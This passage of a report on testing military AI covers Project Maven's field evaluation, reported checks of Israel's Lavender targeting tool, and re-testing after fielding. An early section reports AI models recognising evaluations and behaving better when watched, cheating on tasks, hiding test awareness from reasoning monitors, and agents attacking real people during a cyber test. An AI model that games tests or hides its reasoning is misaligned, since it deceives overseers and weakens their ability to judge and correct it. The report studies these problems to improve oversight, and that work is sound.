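Evaluators learn little from random samples about how an AI system will perform against an enemy who looks for the inputs it handles worst. The enemy might leave behind a document with a hidden instruction telling the system to omit a certain road from its summary. If this trick works once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 299 ordinary documents will probably miss it. An enemy who can plant 1,000 such documents has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

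The army therefore needs adversarial testing as well. Finding no successful attacks is weak evidence if one tester tried for an afternoon, so a useful report includes how long the testers tried, what access they had, how many attempts the first successful attack took and how much damage it could have done.

These tests can cause harm if the system being tested can act. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes how AI agents took sustained action against real people during one of the institute's cyber tests. The institute had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. It then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most testing around the start of October. A military that tests agents on networks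 connected to live systems would need similar precautions before the first run.

### When a model recognises the test

This arithmetic is valid only if a system behaves in use as it does under test. A vehicle detector cannot distinguish a test image from a real one, but many language models can now detect, or at least guess, that someone is testing them.

The British institute examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 percent of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being evaluated to nearly the American level within a few months.

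Awareness of a possible test may not change a model's behaviour. In its own audit, Anthropic looked for signs that such awareness had influenced a choice, and found them in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

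An experiment by peralice suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour, and that the size of the effect can differ between versions. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts at a task that allowed cheating. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did this work in a couple of days on one task and calls it very tentative.

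*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference to its scores, but telling it what the test measured did. A true description and a false one moved the scores substantially in opposite directions. So a test may make a model look safer or less safe than it is, depending partly on what the model infers the testers want.

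More trials don't solve this problem. If a model cheats in 7 percent of obvious tests and 34 percent of ordinary tasks, running 10,000 obvious tests will give the army a precise estimate of the 7 percent rate without showing that the model cheats more often in ordinary tasks.

More realistic tests should help, and AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which people use models. An army has an advantage because it can replay real staff work, including the abbreviations and badly scanned maps. It could also mix test questions into a unit's normal work during a trial period, with officers checking every answer before anyone relies on it. Testers can estimate how much recognizing a test affects a model's results by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test.

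Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Apollo Research (2026), which tests advanced models, calls this a primary way to detect awareness of being tested, but expects more capable models to hide that awareness better. Britain's testers are already concerned about this kind of oversight. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. A contract should at least give testers the full reasoning text, since a summary could leave out the sentence where the model writes that it may be in a test.

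In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model's output describes the people involved as simulated. In the British institute's cyber incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This gives evaluators a good reason to reject the excuse, which suppliers may offer, that a model misbehaved only because it knew the situation wasn't real.

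Good behaviour in a test deserves less weight when the model could easily tell it was being tested. If an army has no better evidence, it can let the model draft summaries of patrol reports, which an officer checks against the originals, without allowing it to send orders or change records.

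## Evaluating with the users during operations: Project Maven

In December 2017 the Pentagon's Project Maven sent image-recognition software to the Middle East that still misidentified many of the objects in its video. The Pentagon had started the project eight months earlier because its drones and other aircraft recorded more video than analysts could watch. The project team gave the software to analysts on real missions without waiting for it to pass a long series of tests, then collected its mistakes and retrained it within days. Maven has since grown into the main AI platform for American commanders, which can seem to support letting users do the testing.

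### The first eight days

Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up Maven in April 2017 as a small team inside the Pentagon's intelligence office. Jack Shanahan, who later led the JAIC, was its director, and Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran the work. The team spent six months on research and development before its first deployment, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

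The first users were analysts watching video from the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that the team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days, and that the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time a few days into the trial and around 80 percent of the time just over a week in.

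Shanahan told reporters that the software needed work on arrival because the new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals that had not appeared in the training video. The first five days of a deployment therefore mattered most, he said (quoted in IBTimes UK). A laboratory test was unlikely to include animals that nobody had known to film. During deployment, analysts corrected the software when it mislabelled something, and the engineers used the corrections to improve it.

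The jump from 60 to 80 percent is impressive, but the article doesn't give the number of objects or explain what counted as correct. If the figure was the share of the software's labels that were right, it left out every car the software failed to label. The team also measured the improvement in the place it had retrained the software for, so accuracy might have started lower again at the next base. Shanahan called the deployment "prototype warfare", and officials had told users not to expect too much.

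### From Google to Palantir

Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its work on military AI. Palantir, which makes software for combining and analysing data, stepped in soon afterwards, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

The project also used many smaller suppliers. The contractor ECS Federal recruited AI companies, gave them a secure place to work and dropped those that did not perform. At least 21 companies took part, and the project sometimes gave several of them the same image-recognition task to compare the results. Palantir later became a joint lead contractor with ECS and the main supplier of the software that users see on their screens.

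That software is the Maven Smart System. Recognition models draw boxes around possible targets in drone and satellite imagery, and the platform puts these on a map with other intelligence. A user can then pick a target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and send the order in the same system. Before this, staff moved the information by hand between eight or nine systems. Cukor recalled that analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

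An analyst could therefore save hours with the platform even if the recognition models were mediocre. The platform's popularity is good evidence that it is convenient, but weak evidence of how many vehicles the models find.

### Who evaluated what

No single body tested Maven. Several organisations each checked part of it, and most of them also wanted it to succeed.

| Evaluator | What it examined | Its interest in the result |
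|---|---|---|
| Project team | Contractors' test reports and the performance of each new version | Had to deliver the system |
| MORSE Corporation, a contractor | New versions, through continuous testing | Worked for the project |
| Army Research Laboratory | Whether contractors delivered what they had promised | Managed the main contracts |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery | How developers build and test recognition models | Also produces such models |
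| XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters for rapid deployment | Whether the system helped its soldiers find and strike targets in exercises | Wanted the system for its own use |

Carnegie Mellon University and its academic partners also did research for Maven under a separate agreement.

The hiring of MORSE shows that the project did not rely on users alone, even in its faster years. But MORSE's results are not public, so outsiders can't compare them with what the users reported.

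### What the inspector general checked

The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined four contracts and the Carnegie Mellon agreement, all awarded between September 2018 and February 2020. Evaluators interviewed officials remotely because of the pandemic. They compared the contracts, weekly and monthly reports, invoices and other records with federal purchasing rules.

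The inspector general found that the team had monitored its contractors well. Officials met the companies every week, went through the finances and reviewed how each version of the algorithms performed. The team's main fault was not writing down its procedures. Other AI projects could not copy its method, and if experienced staff left, their successors might not know what to check. The team produced written procedures and a guide to buying AI before the evaluation came out, so the inspector general closed its recommendation on this issue.

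A second recommendation was that the Pentagon's acquisition office review Maven's methods for wider use. The office agreed, but GAO found four years later that the department was still not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases.

The evaluation checks contract management, and the public version contains no accuracy figures. GAO found that Maven's early contracts lacked well-defined requirements, which makes the contractors' compliance less reassuring, since a contractor can meet every term of a contract that requires too little. The inspector general had also evaluated Maven in 2019, but that report is classified.

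The project's chief was also the technical monitor for all its contracts, so one person was responsible both for getting the AI to users quickly and for checking that the contractors' work was good enough. The inspector general credited this close involvement with much of Maven's success and did not treat it as a conflict. It probably helped, since few people in the Pentagon understood the technology in 2018. But reporting that a version was poor would also have meant reporting a delay in the chief's own project.

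### Testing in the Scarlet Dragon exercises

In 2020, the XVIII Airborne Corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which it used to develop the Maven Smart System. The fullest account is *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The study aimed to explain how the corps had succeeded, and deliberately omitted the system's details. Many of the interviewees had helped build the system, so they had reason to view the project favorably.

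Developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing, feedback and release, timed to match the exercises, which served as the operational tests. Soldiers practised finding a possible target, confirming what it was, deciding whether they could lawfully strike it and passing it to a firing unit. They started with simulations and moved on to live fire at practice targets. Company engineers worked beside them, teaching them to use the software and noting what frustrated them.

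During one period of changing weather, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse. They told the developers, who improved it for different conditions. In other cases, operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. User evaluation worked well here because the people affected by a fault found it quickly, had the authority to stop using the algorithm and could speak directly to someone able to fix it.

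The study reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the speed of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. But the corps did this in exercises, not in a war. The study doesn't give the measurements behind the comparison or report whether the smaller group chose the right targets as often.

General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and championed the work, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, not by technical milestones. This measure kept developers focused on something soldiers needed, but a system could also do well on it by producing targets quickly, whether or not it found the most important ones. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions in an hour. At that rate, a cell of 20 people doing nothing else could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time.

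### Tanks, people and snow

Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven's software. In snow, the software's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Developers have presumably replaced the recognition models used at the time.

These figures don't settle whether the software was worth using. Suppose satellite images contain 1,000 tanks, but analysts have time to study only a tenth of the images. If they spotted 84 percent of the tanks in those images, they would find about 84. Software that scanned every image would find about 600, even at its lower rate. But false alarms, which the published figures don't include, could cancel out that advantage. In snow the software would find fewer than 300 tanks, and a commander who didn't know about the drop might assume that a valley with no tanks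 marked on the map had none.

No newer comparison of people and software on this task seems to be public. Officials have since released figures mostly on speed and the number of users. For example, the corps' deputy commander said in August 2024 that soldiers could pass a target to a firing unit in under a minute (C4ISRNET).

### Accrediting the models

Around 2022 the Pentagon split Maven between two organisations. NGA took over the work on imagery, including the recognition models, while the Pentagon's central AI office paid for the Smart System's licences and managed its text-based functions.

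In September 2024 the NGA announced AGAIM, a pilot programme for accrediting recognition models (NGA, 2024). Accreditation covers how a programme develops its models and how robust its test procedures are. For the vehicle detector, a reviewer might check whether the supplier had kept test images out of the training data and tested the model in several kinds of weather. These checks would catch a supplier whose high score came from a badly designed test. But a careful developer can still produce a model that misses too many vehicles, so an accredited detector would also have to meet the army's own requirement.

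DefenseScoop (2024) reported that NGA wanted accreditation to cover models used across national security. By 2026 it was inviting companies to put their models through a 90-day process, and those that passed could gain an advantage in bidding for contracts, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. A Maven development cycle also lasts 90 days, so if NGA accredited only a particular version, the developers might have replaced it by the end of the process. Approval of a company's methods could last longer, as long as somebody checked that the company still followed them.

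NGA does not appear to have published how many models passed or failed. It also has to judge models like the ones it produces. Its analysts know more about imagery than almost anyone, so it would be wasteful to exclude them from evaluations, but reviewers from outside the agency should examine NGA's own models.

### A permanent programme without a named director

The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, gave these figures and linked the growth to the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, who heads the central AI office, said the system had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Neither official said how many strikes hit the wrong target or how many targets the system had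 failed to find.

On 9 March Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the system a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own line in the budget, by the end of September. The order moved responsibility for it from NGA to the central AI office. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Feinberg wrote that permanent status would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability. The order also let the research and engineering office change the timetable for any task that would delay delivery to the forces. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what the new test standards require.

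Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven grew so fast because it had little structure, and that it probably would not have done so had it started as a formal programme. But the services had not organised proper training, because they tend to wait until a programme is permanent (DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026)). Informal training may be enough for a few hundred enthusiastic users with engineers sitting beside them, but when there are 100,000 users, many will never meet an engineer.

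Permanent status may also change what people use the system for. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that commanders might start directing strikes from it, whereas before they had used it to produce possible targets for people to review. Earlier experience with the system would then be weaker evidence that it was safe, even if the software stayed the same. The language models are changing too. In March the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's Claude, which had powered the system's language functions, and users' experience with Claude can't show how its replacement behaves.

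Someone has to decide when such a change calls for a new test. In November the Pentagon would not confirm who directed the programme. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the post. If the system starts missing trucks, the fault may lie in a recognition model from NGA, in Palantir's software or in the way a unit uses them, and a named director could at least order NGA, Palantir and the unit to investigate.

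The Maven Smart System has so many users that it would almost certainly count as a major AI system under the December 2025 defence act, which would require the Pentagon to assess it by January 2028.

### What users cannot see

When the software draws a box around a tractor and labels it a tank, an analyst can see the mistake and tell the developers. Analysts will notice a tank that the software missed only if they happen to be watching that part of the video, and Maven's purpose is to spare people from watching it. Analysts who stare at screens for 16 hours also can't be relied on to find everything the software misses. Stanley described how they get tired: "they get distracted, they miss things".

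If developers learn only from the mistakes that users report, they can even make a model worse while its users think it is improving. Suppose, as an invented example, that a video contains 100 vehicles:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles found | 60 | 50 |
| False alarms | 40 | 12 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 60% | 81% |
| Vehicles missed | 40 | 50 |

Analysts report the false alarms, and the engineers make the model more cautious. The analysts then see far fewer mistakes on their screens, but the model misses ten more vehicles. There is no evidence that this happened to Maven in 2017, but the two published figures, 60 and 80 percent, would be the same if it had.

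Evidence from strikes has a similar gap. The Maven Smart System can store assessments of the damage after an attack, and these may show that a supposed missile launcher was a water tank. But they cover only the places the military attacked, so they can't show how many launchers it overlooked.

Speed makes even visible mistakes harder to catch. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Commanders still make the final decision, but Manson argues that the ability to cross-check is eroding (GZERO Media (2026)). GZERO Media reports that operators increasingly click "accept" without seeing the basis for a recommendation. CSIS disagrees, arguing that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour because people can check the software's labels quickly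 and easily. Checking a label is easier on one screen than on eight, but CSIS offers no error rates to support its view, and Manson's concern is that users have less time and reason to check at all.

A simple trial could measure some of what users miss. An analyst watches a random sample of video without the software's boxes and marks every vehicle they see. If the analyst finds 70 vehicles and the software had found 50 of those, the software's estimated detection rate is about 71 percent. The true rate is probably lower, because both tend to miss the best-hidden vehicles. The trial takes analysts away from other work, so commanders may be reluctant to allow it during a war.

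The exercises offer a better opportunity because their organisers know where they put each practice target. They can count the targets that nobody found, whether the software failed to mark them or a soldier rejected a correct alert, and repeat the count for each new version. Practice targets may be easier to spot than an enemy who is trying to hide, but the organisers can cover some with nets and hold the exercise in snow.

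## When the unit that uses a system also approves it: Israel

Israel has less trouble than most countries finding soldiers who understand AI. It drafts people with technical talent and can call them back as reservists after they take jobs in industry. At The Studio, an innovation centre in the signals-intelligence Unit 8200, serving soldiers develop AI alongside reservists who work for companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to All Israel News.

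These units build many of their own tools and run some of their work on cloud services bought from American companies. Their developers and users can be in the same organisation, whereas Project Maven had to bring company engineers to the soldiers. Having both in one organisation makes faults quicker to fix, but it also makes it easy for that organisation to build, test, approve and use a tool with no outsider involved.

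### Who evaluates the tools

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describe their targeting procedure in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a page last updated in October 2026. An analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Two tools help the analyst. Habsora ("the Gospel") suggests buildings and other objects to investigate, and Lavender holds information about people. Under IDF rules, neither tool can be the sole basis for choosing a target.

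The analyst, the officer and the commander all judge one target at a time. To learn how often a tool is wrong, somebody has to collect the results of hundreds of its suggestions and look for patterns. The IDF does not name anyone who does this and gives no accuracy figure for either tool.

The research directorate of Israel's defence ministry set up an AI and Autonomy Administration in January 2025. Its job is to "spearhead research, development, and force build-up efforts" across the military, according to the ministry's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025). It may well test the products it pays for, but its testers, like the JAIC's, would work for an organisation that exists to get AI into use.

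### The reported approval of Lavender

The fullest account of how the IDF approved an AI tool is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war.

The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for other people who shared them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 recommends a similar machine and lists suspicious characteristics, such as changing phones every few months or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

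Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a lecture about a tool that it believes is either Lavender or a closely related system. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers train a model on data about some people they believe are militants and a much larger group whom nobody has classified. The method suits intelligence work because agencies rarely keep lists of confirmed civilians. But without such a list, developers can't calculate from the training data how often the model marks civilians as militants, so somebody has to investigate a sample of the people it marks.

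About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence personnel checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it had identified about 90 percent of them correctly. Until then, officers had used Lavender only as an aid. Afterwards, the army let them adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target to make sure it was a man, because the militant groups' military wings have no women.

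The IDF rejects this account. The table separates the claims that rest only on anonymous sources from the one with other support.

| Claim | Evidence | The IDF's public position |
|---|---|---|
| A tool ranked people by their likeness to known militants | A 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, and the anonymous officers | Denies using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and calls Lavender a database |
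| A check of several hundred people found 90 percent accuracy | Anonymous officers | Gives no figure |
| Officers then spent about 20 seconds on a target | Anonymous officers | Analysts must examine every target independently |
| The army lowered the threshold when it ran short of targets | One anonymous senior officer | Does not discuss thresholds |
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Anonymous officers | Lavender is not a list of operatives eligible for attack |
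| The army set a fixed number of civilians it could kill with each junior militant | Anonymous officers | Commanders assess each strike individually |

The lecture that the head of the AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University is hard to reconcile with the IDF's first denial. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". But the lecturer described a tool that found dangerous people by their likeness to known ones, and said "we rank the results and determine the threshold". The lecturer also stressed that humans make the decisions. Because the lecture predates the war, it can't show whether officers later stopped checking.

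A written rule is weak evidence of what people did under pressure, and six officers' accounts can't establish what the whole army did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully verify the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

The disagreement about how much analysts check Lavender's output matters more than the one about whether it is a database. If analysts investigate every name, a tool that is right nine times in ten is a good search aid, and its mistakes mostly waste their time. If they check only whether the target is a man, nearly all the mistakes go through to the next stage. A test that justified using Lavender as a search aid would therefore not justify using it with so little checking.

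Without describing its sources, the IDF could publish how often analysts rejected names that Lavender had ranked highly. If the tool was wrong about a tenth of those names, careful analysts should have rejected roughly that share. A rate close to zero would suggest that they had stopped checking the names.

### What a check of several hundred people can show

If the reported check took place as the officers described it, its size was reasonable, since a random sample of 300 people would leave a margin of error of only a few percentage points. The doubts are about what the checkers counted as correct and how they knew whether a result was correct.

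They checked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. The law allows the IDF to target members of an armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who take a direct part in the fighting. A clerk in a Hamas ministry is affiliated with Hamas but is normally a civilian. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data.

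If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have marked some of Lavender's mistakes as correct. For example, suppose they confirmed 270 of 300 people, or 90 percent, but 30 of the 270 were police officers or civil defence workers who were not fighters. By the legal definition, the tool was right about only 240 people, or 80 percent. A larger sample would have reduced the random error in the estimate, but not the error caused by the definition.

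The checkers may also have relied on the same intelligence as Lavender. B., a senior officer among Abraham's sources, said that most mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. An analyst who looks up the phone's number in the same database will see the militant's name and confirm the machine's result. To catch the error, the analyst needs separate evidence, such as a recent recording of the person's voice. Without it, the check measures how often the analyst's conclusion matches the tool's output, even if both are wrong.

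Lavender's accuracy could also drift from the 90 percent figure from week to week, because people in a war lose, share and replace their phones. Abraham's sources describe a check before wide use but don't mention any later one.

### Moving the threshold

B. said that the army was constantly demanding more targets, and that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the score needed to mark someone adds people who look less like known militants, so the tool is likely to be wrong about more of them. In this invented example, officers lower the threshold until the list doubles:

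| | People marked | Militants | Mistakes | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original threshold | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Added by the lower threshold | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| Whole list | 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 75% |

The list has doubled and the number of mistakes has grown fivefold. A sample taken at the original threshold includes none of the added people, so the officers could still quote 90 percent. They would have to draw a new sample after every change, or check separate samples of people with high, middling and low scores in advance. The second method would also show commanders how many more mistakes they would accept by lowering the threshold.

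Everyone in the unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and B. defended the tool by saying that a statistical method was more trustworthy than a grieving soldier. That is a serious point, because human analysts make mistakes too and nobody has published how many. But Abraham reports that in earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and the list contained a few dozen of them. An error rate of 10 percent means five mistakes in a list of 50 and 3,700 in a list of 37,000. Not everyone on such a list was attacked, but a tool that is as accurate as the people it replaces can still cause far more wrongful deaths if its list is much longer.

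Another officer said that a war leaves no time to investigate every junior militant. If each name took 20 seconds, 200 analysts could go through 37,000 names in about an hour. If each took an hour, they would need about 19 ten-hour days. That is a long delay for an army under pressure, but the war has lasted much longer, and the analysts could have started with the people who posed the most danger.

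### Why an average hides the harm

A mistaken name on a target list can kill a family, while a false alarm from the vehicle detector wastes 20 seconds of an analyst's time. Abraham's sources said that the army usually attacked suspected junior militants at home, often with unguided bombs, and that in the first weeks of the war it allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each militant. The IDF denies that it approved strikes by category, and told the Guardian that most of its munitions were precision-guided.

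Suppose an army uses a list that is 90 percent accurate to strike 100 homes, each containing the marked person and five others who are not militants, and everyone inside dies. Of the 600 dead, 90 are militants. The other 510, or 85 percent, include 60 people in the ten homes marked by mistake and 450 in the homes of correctly identified militants. A commander who hears only the accuracy figure may not realise how many of the dead are not militants. To judge the use of the tool, the evaluators would have to report expected deaths as well as how many names are correct.

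A test of Lavender alone can't show how often strikes hit the intended militant, because a strike also depends on other tools. One of them, "Where's Daddy?", used phone locations to alert officers when a marked person reached a certain place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF had a tool with this function, and warned that phone locations are too imprecise to show that someone is in a particular building. If Lavender were right about 90 percent of people and the phone tool about 80 percent of locations, and their mistakes were unrelated, the target would be a militant who was at home in only 72 of 100 strikes.

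The IDF also has to estimate how many civilians are near a target. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data that the army had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used the data for, but it resembled press descriptions of a system for tracking evacuation and planning attacks. If planners relied on the figures, an evaluator should have asked how the army corrected them after it ordered more than a million people to leave the north.

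### Military lawyers and the state comptroller

Israeli commanders must consider legal advice before a strike, and the IDF's rules define which people and objects are lawful targets. A lawyer can advise that membership of Hamas's military wing makes someone a target, but depends on intelligence officers to establish whether a particular man is a member. Human Rights Watch points out that the law also presumes that people are civilians. So before lawyers can advise on a tool's use, they need to know how often it is wrong and about whom.

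The State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, could examine this arrangement from outside the army. Its 2024 audit, *Artificial Intelligence – National Preparedness*, covered the defence ministry but focused on plans, budgets and infrastructure. It found, for example, that the research directorate had signed a contract for a Hebrew and Arabic language model on the last day of a three-year programme. The published abstract mentions wartime use of AI only in passing. According to The Jerusalem Post, a 2026 audit found that Israel still had no long-term national AI plan.

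The comptroller may have examined targeting tools in secret. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Foreword* (2025) explains that a parliamentary subcommittee had allowed only parts of some defence audits to be published. The comptroller withheld all of another report from both parliament and the public, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Audit of Aerial Defense in the Defense Establishment* (2025). Secrecy is reasonable for the weak points of an air defence system, but it means the public can't tell whether anyone outside the army has ever checked Lavender.

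Dahan, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in a Hebrew article on cyber threats to unmanned military systems, propose a framework for auditing the AI inside them. Dahan heads the comptroller's division that audits the defence establishment. The framework would require a military to record who labels its data, who verifies the labels and how often they are wrong. The military would run a fixed set of tests on each new version of a model before using it. It would also have to watch for drift, practise returning to an earlier version, and have a procedure for when the model becomes unreliable. Auditors would ask which errors a model makes as well as how many.

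These questions would expose most of the weaknesses in the reported check of Lavender. The article is a proposal, though, and deals with drones and robots, not tools that rank people. It also focuses mainly on enemies who tamper with an AI system, so auditors would have to extend it to an army's own mistakes, such as a loose definition or a lower threshold.

### Microsoft cuts off a unit

Microsoft, a supplier, is the only outside body known to have stopped part of this work. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an IDF unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this use. On 15 August the company announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy (Microsoft, 2025).

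On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" for a unit in the defence ministry (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The services included cloud storage and AI. Microsoft could do this because it ran the computers itself, whereas Anthropic had no such power over the Pentagon's copy of Claude. But Microsoft began its formal review only after a newspaper reported the surveillance, so it had apparently not learned enough about what its customer was doing from running the computers.

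Unit 8200 seems to have coped. Within days of the Guardian's article, it moved the recordings out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to intelligence sources whose account the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Neither the IDF nor Amazon responded to the Guardian. A military without such engineers might have lost the data or spent months recovering it. Any tool that relied on a Microsoft service, for example to transcribe Arabic calls, would also need retesting.

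Suppliers also differ in what they will enforce. In October 2025 +972 Magazine reported that Google and Amazon had agreed to disregard their own terms of service to win Project Nimbus, an Israeli government cloud contract. The digital rights group EFF said that neither company had substantively answered its questions about human rights. A customer that objects to one supplier's limits may therefore find another supplier without them. Microsoft was enforcing a rule against mass surveillance but did not test whether the unit's tools picked the right people, which is hard for a supplier to do without seeing secret intelligence.

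### Changes in 2026

In March 2026, while Israel was at war with Iran and in Lebanon, the commander of the IDF's Matzpen software unit said that everyone from headquarters to the soldier in the field now had "the same system with the same data" (Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*). Sharing a system helps units coordinate and avoid attacking one another, but it also weakens any check by a second person. If the system mistakenly labels a house as a weapons store, the analyst, the commander and the pilot may all see that label and approve the target because of the same error.

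In September the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, announced a new branch for unmanned systems and AI, which was to open by early December (CTech's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare*). The IDF was still setting it up at the start of December, according to Sky News Arabia. CTech describes robots on land, at sea and in the air, including some that work without human combat teams, but mentions no separate test organisation. The branch would be a natural place for one, as long as its testers did not report to the officers who develop the robots.

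### What technical depth gives a military

Israel's engineers can build a tool for a new war, change it within days and move it when a supplier withdraws. If Abraham's sources are right, they also took a random sample within two weeks of the war's start, which many armed forces could not have managed. The reported failures came afterwards, when officers treated one average from that sample as permission to use the system for a different purpose, lower its threshold and check its output less. More engineers in the same unit would probably not have prevented that, because their commanders were shouting for more targets.

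A small separate team could have checked 100 names a week against the legal definition of a militant, using evidence that Lavender had not seen. It could have reported the results, broken down by Lavender's scores, to a commander who did not need more targets. At four hours per name, this would have taken ten people working 40 hours a week. The team would also have needed the authority to return Lavender to its earlier role as an aid when the results got worse, even when the army had run out of targets.

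## Re-testing and withdrawing systems after fielding

The Israeli officers who described Lavender mentioned only one check of its accuracy. Suppose an army buys a vehicle detector and approves it for open country without snow, in daylight and at dusk. To avoid relying on one old result, the army should decide before the first mission what it will measure in service, which changes require a new test, and who can switch the detector off.

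### A baseline and a weekly check

The army first records how the detector performed at approval. This baseline includes the version number, alarm threshold, camera, drone's computer and test results. In this invented example, the detector found 91 percent of vehicles. The baseline should also include simple measures that software can compare with current values every day, such as the usual brightness of the footage and the number of alerts per hour. CSIS wants scores from the British AI Model Arena to serve as such a baseline and trigger a new evaluation when performance falls, but it found no defined way to do this yet.

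The army's logs show what the detector flagged. To estimate what it missed, the army can run a weekly version of the trial proposed for Maven. An analyst marks 100 vehicles in random footage from many flights without seeing the detector's boxes, and the army investigates if the detector found fewer than 85 of them.

| True detection rate | Chance that one weekly check leads to an investigation |
|---|---|
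| 91% (no change) | 2% |
| 86% | 32% |
| 80% | 87% |

With this rule, the army would investigate needlessly about once a year. It would probably notice a fall to 80 percent in the first week, but would take about three weeks on average to notice a fall to 86 percent.

The baseline has to stay fixed. If the army compares each month only with the month before, a detector that loses one percentage point a month will never look much worse, even after it has lost 12 points in a year. Richard and colleagues warn that monitoring software that updates its own thresholds can miss a slow decline for the same reason, and they recommend pairing it with a fixed reference.

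### When snow falls

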